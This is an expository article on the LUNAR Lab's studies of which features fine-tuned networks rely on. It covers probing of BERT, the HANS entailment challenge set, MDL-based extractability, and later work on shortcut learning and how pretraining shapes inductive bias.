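# The LUNAR Lab's experiments on inductive biases and concept unit tests in neural networks

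## What a network encodes and what it uses

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the answers in the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. This is difficult partly because a network can contain information about a property of its input without its answers depending on that property. Two studies from the Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab at Brown University address this problem. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which properties a language model's answers will depend on. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) asked whether networks that classify images contain anything that deserves to be called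 a concept.

### How a language model learns

Both studies start from networks that other people had already trained. In pre-training, engineers train a network on a broad body of data, usually with a task that needs no human labels. BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, learned by filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another in an English corpus of 3.3 billion words (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*). Engineers then fine-tune the network by training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative".

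A network computes lists of numbers, called vectors, between its input and its output. Each vector is a representation of the input. BERT produces a vector for each word or piece of a word, and the vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" has different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan".

Training examples seldom determine which rule a network should learn. Suppose every picture labelled "yes" shows a red circle and every picture labelled "no" shows a blue square. Sorting by colour or by shape would fit these examples perfectly, but the two rules give different answers for a red square. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer one rule over another when the training data fit both. A network that tends to answer "yes" for the red square has an inductive bias towards colour.

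### What probes found in BERT

One way to find out what a network encodes is to train a probing classifier. Researchers freeze the network's weights, run sentences through it, collect the vectors it produces, and train a small separate classifier to predict a given property from them. If the weights weren't frozen, training could alter the network's representations to fit the probe. The property might be semantic role, which is who did what to whom. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the pusher and John is the one pushed.

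*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) probed BERT and three other models for eight kinds of linguistic label. For semantic roles, the probe predicted a phrase's role from only the vectors for that phrase and the verb, so any information it used from the rest of the sentence had to be in those vectors already. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 100 as perfect) was 91.3 on the smaller version of BERT and 92.3 on the larger. Later papers quote this result as "over 90% accuracy".

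Part of that score comes from the words alone. When Tenney and colleagues gave the probe BERT's basic word vectors, which carry no information about context, it still scored about 75 and 76, so context added some 16 points. Context helped much less on a set of pronoun puzzles that call for subtler inference, where the smaller BERT scored 54.9 and the word vectors scored 54.3. For semantic roles, the evidence is good that BERT's vectors hold the information, but a probe cannot show whether BERT's own answers depend on it, because the probe is a different classifier with its own training.

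### The entailment study

A challenge set tests behaviour directly, using examples that a model gets wrong if it relies on the wrong feature. The red square is such an example for a learner that sorts by colour when it should sort by shape.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a set for natural language inference. In this task a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The usual training set, MNLI, has 392,702 sentence pairs labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". For instance, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

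McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, a shortcut they named the lexical overlap heuristic. Of the MNLI training pairs with full overlap, 2,158 are labeled "entailment" and 261 are not, so the shortcut is right on about 90% of them. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), and a model could handle these with a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

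They also defined two narrower versions. Under the subsequence heuristic, a model accepts any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise. Under the constituent heuristic, it accepts any hypothesis that is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. For each of the three heuristics, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. These 30,000 pairs make up HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible. They avoided pairs such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", because a model could reject the second sentence for its oddity without attending to word order.

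The table gives the counts in MNLI and the accuracy of BERT after fine-tuning on MNLI. The counts overlap because each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. Chance accuracy on HANS is 50%.

| Heuristic | A pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
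| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

The same model scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. Three older kinds of network also scored well on that test and did as badly as BERT or worse on most of the hard pairs. BERT scored 0% on the simplest template, which swaps subject and object. In Lovering and colleagues' own example of this error, the model answers that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer".

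People find HANS harder than MNLI, but unlike the models, they do about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs. The 95 crowd workers averaged 76%, with 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed pairs. Three annotators with training in linguistics averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, and its accuracy rose to 100%, after rounding, on every part of HANS. The architecture could therefore support the right answers, but it is less clear how much grammar the retraining taught. In one variant, they left subject-object swaps out of the added data, and BERT still got all the swaps right. But it scored only 20% on another omitted template, in which the first sentence contains every word of the second and does entail it ("The athlete who the judges admired called the manager" and "The judges admired the athlete"). BERT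 would produce both results if retraining had made it generally more likely to answer "non-entailment".

These results all concern networks from 2016 to 2019. BERT was a leading model then, but the language models of 2026 are far more capable. The study shows one way a network can fail, but its percentages should not be applied to current systems.

### Two results that did not fit together

The probing study and the entailment study examined the same pre-trained network, the smaller public release of BERT, and both list McCoy and Pavlick among their authors. BERT's vectors distinguish the one who follows from the one who is followed, according to the probing study, but a classifier built on BERT treats the two as interchangeable, according to the entailment study.

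McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that fine-tuning had erased the grammatical information, since MNLI is tiny compared with the text used to pre-train BERT. They also pointed to earlier work in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires telling subjects from objects. They concluded that BERT most likely had this information, but that MNLI provided too little training signal for using it in inference. Their argument is reasonable but indirect, because they did not probe the network again after fine-tuning.

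### Target and spurious features

Lovering and colleagues restated the problem in terms that apply to any task with two labels. A feature is a property that an input either has or lacks. The target feature, *t*, is the one that determines the correct label. Formally, there is some function *f* such that *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *y* for every input *x* with label *y*. Any other feature is spurious, and the spurious features of interest, written *s*, are those that often go with the correct label in training. In the lawyer example, *t* is whether the premise entails the hypothesis and *s* is whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The two features divide all possible examples into four groups:

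| Group | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Answer from overlap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The lawyer was followed by the judge. | The judge followed the lawyer. | Entailment | Entailment |
| *s*-only | The lawyer followed the judge. | The judge followed the lawyer. | Non-entailment | Entailment |
| *t*-only | He bent down to study the tiny little jeweled gears. | He bent down to examine the decorated gears. | Entailment | Non-entailment |
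| Neither | You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |

A model that relies on *s* gives itself away only where the last two columns differ. For the lexical overlap heuristic as McCoy and colleagues define it, which covers only pairs with full overlap, that means the *s*-only pairs, and ordinary test sets contain very few of them, because their makers draw them from the same source as the training data. The 261 exceptions in MNLI are fewer than 7 in every 10,000 training pairs. At that rate the 9,815 pairs that researchers commonly use for testing would include six or seven. A model that got every one of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point. (Pairs with full overlap of either label are rare too, about 0.6% of the training set, so this shortcut cannot be what earns a model most of its 84%.)

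In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. The 0% in the earlier study was therefore at the bottom of a wide range, although the average copy still scored far below chance. They suggested that the scores varied because many different settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well, and BERT's inductive bias is too weak to favour one of them consistently.

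### The lab and its two questions

Ellie Pavlick leads the LUNAR Lab, which aims to understand how language works and to build computational models that understand it the way people do, according to the Brown home page *Ellie Pavlick*. The lab also studies concepts, reasoning and generalization, often with cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers. Pavlick is also a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The home page still lists Pavlick as "Assistant Professor", but the profile *Ellie Pavlick* at Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign lists the posts of Briger Family Distinguished Associate Professor of Computer Science and associate professor of linguistics and of cognitive and psychological sciences. The named chair also appears in the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Community Spotlight* (2024). Charles Lovering, the first author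 of both studies, completed a doctorate at Brown in 2023 and then became a research scientist at Kensho Technologies, according to Lovering's personal website.

The entailment work left open why a fine-tuned model would rely on a spurious feature when the network's representations also contain the target feature and the training data support the target feature better. In the 2021 study, Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities together predict which feature the model uses. The first is how easily each feature can be read from the pre-trained network, which they measured in bits, and the second is the share of training examples that are *s*-only.

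In their 2022 study, Lovering and Pavlick asked what it would take to say that a network has a concept. A probe might find "oval" in a network's representation of a picture, just as probes found semantic roles in BERT. Lovering and Pavlick drew stricter requirements from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. One is that removing "oval" from the representation should change the network's answers in the expected way.

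## The 2021 experiment: which feature will a fine-tuned model use?

Lovering and colleagues expected a trade-off between how easily a model can extract the target feature and how much evidence it needs against the spurious one. If the target feature is easier to extract than the spurious one, a model should need little evidence before using it. If the target feature is much harder to extract, the model may keep using the spurious feature despite much contrary evidence.

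*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020), a forerunner to this study, found that adding counterexamples to a small network's training data helped less when the target feature was much harder to extract. When counterexamples made up no more than about 1% of the training data, they tended to move the network to a different rule that still used the spurious feature.

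### Evidence in the training data

Lovering and colleagues began with training sets that contained only two of the four groups in the lawyer example, half "both" and half "neither". In these sets *t* and *s* always occur together, so a model that relies on either one gets every training example right. The researchers then added *s*-only examples. The *s*-only rate is the share of these examples in the whole training set, so a set of 10 that includes 2 of them has a rate of 0.2.

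They kept *t*-only examples out of training, reasoning that real datasets always contain some shortcuts and that researchers trying to correct a model usually add evidence against the shortcut.

The *s*-only error is the share of *s*-only test examples that the trained model gets wrong. It is 100% for a model that answers from *s* alone and 0% for one that answers from *t* alone. When Lovering and colleagues write that a model "uses" a feature, they mean only that its answers are consistent with that feature.

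### Extractability in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed judging a probe by a number of bits instead of its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has a set of inputs with their labels, Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same predictive model, Alice needs −log₂ *p* bits to send a label to which the model assigns probability *p*. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, one with 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits, and one with 0.01 takes about 6.6 bits. The message is therefore shorter when the model predicts the labels well, and confident mistakes add the most bits.

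Bob does not start with a trained model, and sending one would cost bits too. The online code avoids this by having Alice and Bob train identical models as the labels arrive:

1. They agree on a network, its starting weights and its training procedure. They divide the data into blocks that roughly double in size, from 0.1% of the data at the start to 50% at the end.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a model. With *K* possible labels, each costs log₂ *K* bits, which is 1 bit when there are two.
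3. Both train the network on the first block. They get identical results, and Alice uses the trained network to encode the second block.
4. Both train on the first two blocks together, and Alice encodes the third. They continue until Bob has every label.

If the first block holds *n*₁ labels and there are *S* blocks, the total length is

*L* = *n*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels of block *i*+1, given its inputs), summed over *i* = 1 to *S* − 1,

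where *p*ᵢ is the network after training on the first *i* blocks. Nobody sends an actual message, since researchers only need the sum. It is small when the network predicts well after seeing few examples, so it corresponds roughly to the area under a curve of the network's loss (its prediction error) against the amount of training data.

Voita and Titov showed why this can be more informative than accuracy. They probed the lowest layer of ELMo, an earlier language model, for each word's part of speech and for a tag they had assigned to each word at random. The probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the parts of speech (93.7%), because it could memorize the random tags. But sending the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the parts of speech.

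To measure MDL(*s*), Lovering and colleagues trained a classifier to tell *s*-only examples from "neither" examples, two groups that differ in *s* but not in *t*. They measured MDL(*t*) in a similar way. Relative extractability is MDL(*s*) divided by MDL(*t*), so a value above 1 means the target feature is easier to extract.

### The test on number sequences

The first test used sequences of 10 symbols from a vocabulary of 50,000. The classifier was a small LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The spurious feature was the presence of the symbol 2 for all four target features. Each training set had 200,000 examples, and Lovering and colleagues replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them with *s*-only examples. The test set had 1,000 examples from each of the four groups.

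| Target feature | Shortened example | MDL(*s*), kilobits | MDL(*t*), kilobits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| Begins with a duplicate | 5 5 11 12 2 | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Has adjacent duplicates | 11 12 3 3 2 | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| First equals last | 7 2 11 12 7 | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

The network made no errors when the target was "contains 1" once 200 training examples, or 0.1% of the training set, were *s*-only. It failed on "first equals last" even when a large share of the training data contradicted the spurious feature.

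Both results fit the hypothesis, but the test is weak. Three of the four ratios are nearly the same, so it in effect compares one easy target with three very hard ones. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that more features with a wider spread would have strengthened the result. The two longest codes are also hard to interpret. Sending 200,000 binary labels without a model takes 200 kilobits, and both codes are longer than that because the network overfit the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes on the next ones. Their lengths therefore partly reflect how badly the network handled small samples. Since this network had no pre-training, the test could not show what pre-training contributes.

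### The test on English sentences

In the second test, pre-trained models judged whether English sentences were grammatically acceptable. Lovering and colleagues generated the sentences from templates for three constructions. In subject-verb agreement, the verb must match its subject in number. Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" and "any", which need a negative or similar context. In a filler-gap sentence, a word such as "what" stands in for an object missing later in the sentence. The target feature was whether the sentence obeyed the rule for its construction.

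| Construction | Spurious feature | "Both" example (acceptable) | *s*-only example (unacceptable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The noun before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| Negative polarity | The sentence contains a negation word | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
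| Filler-gap | The main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday. | I knew what he recognized someone yesterday. |

Other spurious features included sentence length and the presence of particular words. The experiment used 20 pairs of target and spurious features, with seven for agreement, four for negative polarity and nine for filler-gap sentences. Training began with 2,000 examples, so the lowest rate above zero, 0.1%, meant about two *s*-only sentences. Lovering and colleagues ran every condition three times with different random seeds.

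They tested four pre-trained language models: BERT, RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT), GPT-2 and T5. They also tested an LSTM that started from GloVe vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence.

Two of BERT's agreement pairs show how the ratio works. In the first, acceptable sentences begin with particular words such as "often". Detecting those words took BERT 12 bits and detecting correct agreement took 150, so the ratio is 12/150 = 0.08. The hypothesis predicts that BERT will need many *s*-only examples before it stops relying on the opening word. In the second pair, the verb in acceptable sentences also agrees with the nearest noun. Detecting agreement with the nearest noun took 305 bits and detecting agreement with the subject took 113, so the ratio is 305/113 = 2.70, and BERT should follow the subject after seeing few or no *s*-only examples. Apart from two outliers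 at about 10 and 11, BERT's ratios run from 0.05 to 2.70, a much better spread than in the number test.

The results mostly went as predicted. For pairs with high ratios, the pre-trained models answered *s*-only test sentences correctly even when the training data contained no such sentences, so that nothing in it favoured *t* over *s*. The models needed far more evidence for pairs with low ratios.

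Lovering and colleagues averaged each model's F-score on each pair over all *s*-only rates and test groups, then correlated this average with relative extractability. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both quantities put the pairs in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if there is no relation. For each model, they included only pairs where it could detect each feature separately with at least 90% accuracy. In the table, "n.s." marks correlations that are not statistically significant.

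| Model | Ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) | Difference MDL(*s*) − MDL(*t*) | MDL(*t*) alone | MDL(*s*) alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.96 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.26 (n.s.) | 0.80 |
| T5 | 0.57 | 0.73 | −0.91 | 0.04 (n.s.) |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| GloVe LSTM | 0.14 (n.s.) | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.12 (n.s.) | 0.44 (n.s.) |

The ratio predicts behaviour in all four pre-trained models. The GloVe network could learn only 11 of the 20 pairs, and on most of those it needed an *s*-only rate of 50% regardless of the ratio, which left little variation to predict.

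The table gives less support to the ratio as the right formula. The plain difference predicts better for three of the four pre-trained models. For T5, the target feature's difficulty alone is the best predictor, so the spurious feature's difficulty may have mattered little. T5 is also a special case because Lovering and colleagues had trouble training it in its usual text-to-text format and attached a classification layer instead. Each correlation is based on at most 20 feature pairs from three constructions.

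The result also depends on the scoring measure. An earlier version of the paper, on Tal Linzen's website, reports different correlations because Lovering and colleagues used the lowest *s*-only rate at which a model's F-score passed 0.99. The final version keeps this measure in an appendix. Under this measure, a negative correlation supports the hypothesis, because models should need less evidence as the ratio rises. The appendix reports correlations of −0.79 for BERT, −0.71 for RoBERTa and −0.55 for T5, but only −0.29 for GPT-2, which is not significant. The measure is coarse, since it can take only seven values, but the evidence for GPT-2 is clearly weaker than the main table suggests.

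### What the bits measure

Probing accuracy did not predict which feature a model would use, with or without the pairs that Lovering and colleagues left out. Each pre-trained model could detect both features with at least 90% accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairs, so accuracy hardly distinguished the pairs, while the code lengths differed by a factor of ten or more. This helps explain the puzzle from the entailment study, since being able to read semantic roles from BERT with over 90% accuracy is little evidence that a fine-tuned BERT will use them.

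However, the classifiers in this study differ from ordinary probes. Voita and Titov froze the language model and trained only the probe, while Lovering and colleagues let training change all the model's weights, as in fine-tuning. Their MDL therefore measures how quickly the whole model can learn to detect a feature during fine-tuning. The overlap with the main task is greater for the target feature, because in the English test they estimated MDL(*t*) by training the model to separate *s*-only from "both" examples, which the main task also requires. Some correlation between MDL and the main-task results was likely from the start.

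The finding is still informative. In the MDL runs, the model learned each feature separately, and the results predicted its behavior when both features were available. But the experiment supports a claim about learning speed better than it supports the broader conclusion that probes measure a representation's inductive biases.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) comes closer to testing that conclusion. It uses a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, and reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between what the probe could read before fine-tuning and how well the model generalized afterwards. The result held in all 11 models, which had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. However, the paper studies how knowledge generalizes, not whether a model uses a target or a spurious feature.

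A short code is also ambiguous. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that MDL does not cleanly separate fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. BERT's 113 bits for subject agreement could mean either that BERT had already learned the rule in pre-training or that it could pick the rule up quickly. This matters for Lovering and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning may fail to bring out a feature that is not extractable enough beforehand.

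MDL also depends on dataset size. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, compared how well ELMo's three layers predict parts of speech. With 461 examples the lowest layer had the shortest code, and with 474,838 the middle layer did. They proposed counting only the loss above a chosen tolerance, so that the total stops growing once the probe reaches that tolerance. Lovering and colleagues compared features rather than representations, but the ratio of two features' MDLs might similarly be slightly above 1 on a small dataset and below 1 on a large one.

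### Another definition of inductive bias

Immer and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations*, proposed a measure from Bayesian statistics. It scores a representation *R* together with a type of probe *P* on the labels *y* of one task. Before training, every possible setting θ of the probe's weights has a prior probability, and every setting gives the correct labels some probability. The average over all settings is the model evidence:

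*p*(*y* | *R*, *P*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *R*, *P*, θ) *p*(θ | *P*) dθ

The evidence is high when the representation makes the task easy, so that many plausible settings already fit the labels. Immer and colleagues define the inductive bias of *R* for the task as the highest evidence that any type of probe achieves, so the score does not depend on one researcher's choice of probe. fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, sometimes scores higher than BERT on this measure.

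The two approaches are mathematically close. The logarithm of the evidence is the sum of each label's log-probability given the earlier labels. An online code adds up the same kind of terms, so the evidence also corresponds to a code length. The definition by Immer and colleagues is more principled, but it rates a representation for one task at a time. Lovering and colleagues compared two features that compete within one task and checked the comparison against what fine-tuned models did.

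### The missing *t*-only examples

The English test had no *t*-only sentences because many were impossible to build. An acceptable sentence with "ever" must contain some word that permits it, such as "no", and a model can memorize a list of such words. An acceptable filler-gap sentence must contain both a word like "what" and a gap. Lovering and colleagues note that *t*-only sentences could have been built for agreement and would have strengthened their case.

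The lack of these sentences affects the measurement of MDL(*t*) only slightly. On the number sequences, where both direct and indirect estimates were possible, the two methods ranked the four features in the same order, although one gave 398 kilobits for "first equals last" and the other gave 607.

The effect on the main result is more serious. A model that answers "acceptable" only when *t* and *s* are both present would be right on all "both", "neither" and *s*-only sentences. It would get a perfect score on the English test while still depending on the spurious feature, because it is wrong only on *t*-only sentences, which that test did not include. The number test did include *t*-only examples, and although every network eventually did well on the "both" group, not all did well on the *t*-only group. A model with a low *s*-only error on the English test therefore no longer answers from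 *s* alone, but it may still be using *s*.

### Correlation and cause

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Another property of the feature, such as how often it appears in the pre-training text, could affect both. To investigate this, they suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes one feature easier to extract, then fine-tuning it to see whether it uses that feature more.

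Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, describes the lack of a causal link between probe and model as one of probing's main limitations. It cites the LUNAR Lab's 2021 study as a contrast to earlier reports that probes and models disagree, but it also cites Tamkin and colleagues, who found that the representations on which probes score highest are not always the ones that matter most in fine-tuning.

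Lovering and colleagues did not compute how many bits BERT needs for semantic roles and for word overlap, the case that prompted the study, so their account of the lawyer error extrapolates from grammar judgments. It does give a testable standard, which is that a feature is encoded well enough when the model can extract it as easily as surface features such as which words occur. On this account, BERT confuses the lawyer with the judge because it can match words much more easily than it can work out who followed whom, and the few counterexamples in MNLI are too weak to make up the difference.

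## Later tests: reinforcement learning, image classifiers and theory

Since the 2021 study, researchers have tried other training methods, other kinds of data and larger models. Most did not measure extractability, so their results are only indirect evidence about the 2021 hypothesis. The exception is *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023), which kept both original measurements, MDL and the *s*-only rate, and changed the training method.

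### Reinforcement learning with GPT-2

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Cruz and colleagues started with a small GPT-2 that had already been given extra training on film reviews. It read a 16-token prompt from a review (a token is a word or piece of a word) and wrote 48 more tokens. A second model rated how positive the resulting text was. The reward was high for positive text if the prompt had the target feature, and for negative text if it did not.

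The researchers created most of the features by adding short prefixes to the reviews. As in 2021, they trained on "both", "neither" and *s*-only prompts. The last column gives the *s*-only rate at which GPT-2 began to earn high rewards on *s*-only test prompts.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(*s*), bits | MDL(*t*), bits | Ratio | *s*-only rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening dash | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
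| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The article "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| "$" after any "#" | "#" | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | None |
| "$" before any "#" | "#" | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | None |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | None |

The 2021 hypothesis predicts this order. When training included no *s*-only prompts, the average reward on *s*-only and *t*-only test prompts also rose with the ratio.

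The 50% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. At that rate, half of the training prompts are *s*-only and a quarter are "neither", so three quarters call for negative text. GPT-2's reward on "both" prompts dropped sharply here, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Such a model earns full reward on *s*-only prompts without detecting the target feature. The 1% and 5% figures don't have this problem, but the ratios behind them are 0.65 and 0.57, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so their order could easily be due to chance.

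Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on "neither" prompts, which they took as a sign that training had not worked. They regard such filtering as normal practice in reinforcement learning. But because negative text is the right response to "neither", the filter removes a model that always writes positive text and keeps one that always writes negative text.

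Unlike the English test of 2021, this one included *t*-only prompts, and the results on them were mixed. In the rating task, more *s*-only training examples led to higher rewards on *t*-only prompts. When the target was the opening dash, GPT-2 did well on *t*-only prompts with no *s*-only training. In most of the other tasks, *s*-only examples did not teach the model to respond to the target feature when it appeared alone. A model that writes positive text only when both features are present would produce this pattern. Cruz and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may have learned the three training groups separately and had no rule for the fourth.

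They found similar results in four tasks where the reward concerned toxicity and with a larger GPT-2, though hardware limits led them to reuse the smaller model's MDL values for the larger one. They also trained a small transformer from scratch to continue a string of ten digits with a rising or falling sequence. An *s*-only rate of 10% was enough for a reward above 0.9 when the target was "contains 1" (ratio 1.01), but not when it was "first digit equals last" (ratio 0.29). So the 2021 pattern carries over to reinforcement learning in small models.

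### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied the same trade-off in networks that classify images and lists of numbers. They distinguished a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, or whatever makes a network use the feature more than its predictivity justifies. In Lovering and colleagues' design, raising the *s*-only rate lowers the spurious feature's predictivity. At a rate of 0.2, the spurious feature matches the label in 80% of training examples and the target feature matches it in all of them.

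In the main experiments, each input was a list of 100 numbers built from two hidden values, a core feature and a shortcut. Hermann and colleagues multiplied each value by a scale factor, spread it over the 100 numbers in a random direction, and added the two results. A larger factor makes a feature more available without making it more predictive. They then measured each trained network's shortcut bias, which is how much more it relies on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier for the same data does. They used that classifier as the baseline because the two features are correlated, so some use of the shortcut may be optimal.

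When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias grew as the researchers added layers. Linear networks, which only compute weighted sums, showed little bias, while networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer showed a clear one.

Hermann and colleagues support this with a theory of very wide networks that have one hidden layer. In this theory, a linear network has no availability bias. A network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, is more sensitive to whichever feature *i* has the larger product *a*ᵢμᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is the feature's scale and μᵢ is its strength, which increases with predictivity. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The ReLU network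 is therefore more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's scale is more than 1.28/1.04 ≈ 1.24 times the core feature's. The proof replaces the exact ReLU formula with an approximation and assumes that the data vary little within each class. It gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

The pattern also appeared in images. When each image contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background or turning the background grey made the network more accurate on birds shown against the wrong background.

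Most of these networks had no pre-training. The exception was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hermann and colleagues froze it and trained only a new final layer. Changes to the background affected this network too. The researchers conclude that pre-training helped and can alter how available a feature is. However, they compared this network with a smaller ResNet-18 trained entirely from scratch, so the difference could also come from the architecture or from freezing the weights.

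Availability and extractability both describe how easily a network can pick up a feature. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability in a particular pre-trained model and then checked whether it correlated with the model's use of the feature. Hermann and colleagues instead changed a feature's availability in the input and observed the effect, so they have the causal evidence that the 2021 study lacked. However, they never measured how easily their networks could learn each feature separately. For the photographs, they inferred that the background was more available from the network's overuse of it, which would be circular if they had not then manipulated the background. Their results make the 2021 hypothesis more plausible, but do not test its claim that a measurement on a pre-trained model predicts what fine-tuning will do.

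### Why pre-training might favour a feature

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact answer for a very simple network, which multiplies each input number by a coefficient and adds up the results. Each coefficient is built from products of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight, so the network learns differently from ordinary linear regression even though it computes the same kind of function.

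After pre-training, the researchers reset the second layer, keep the strength of the first-layer weights, and fine-tune. If the fine-tuning data are too few to determine the coefficients, many settings fit them perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that training selects the setting with the lowest total cost, where a coefficient *z* costs

*q*(*z*) = (√*k* / 4) · [1 − √(1 + 4*z*²/*k*) + (2*z*/√*k*) · arcsinh(2*z*/√*k*)].

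The number *k* differs between input dimensions and depends on *b*, the coefficient that the dimension had after pre-training:

*k* = (2*c*(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (*b*/*c*)²)) + γ²)².

Here *c* is the overall size of the weights before pre-training, λ compares the sizes of the two layers and runs from −1 to 1, and γ is the value the researchers reset the second layer to. When *c* = 1, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a dimension that pre-training did not use has *b* = 0 and *k* = 16, so the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is about 0.12. With the same settings, a dimension whose pre-trained coefficient was 10 has a *k* of about 488, and the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is about 0.023, so reusing the old feature incurs less than a fifth of the penalty.

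The formula also applies to two features that always occur together in fine-tuning, as *s* and *t* do when the *s*-only rate is zero. Suppose their coefficients must add up to 1, and pre-training gave one feature a coefficient of 10 and did not use the other. The solution with the smallest penalty divides the total in proportion to √*k*, which is 22.1 for the first feature and 4 for the second. The pre-trained feature therefore gets a coefficient of about 0.85, and the other gets about 0.15. But with only these two features, a single *s*-only example would force the coefficient of *s* to zero, because the network must fit every training example exactly. The theory can therefore explain why a model would favour one feature when both fit the data equally well, but in this simple case it does not explain why real models often need hundreds of counterexamples.

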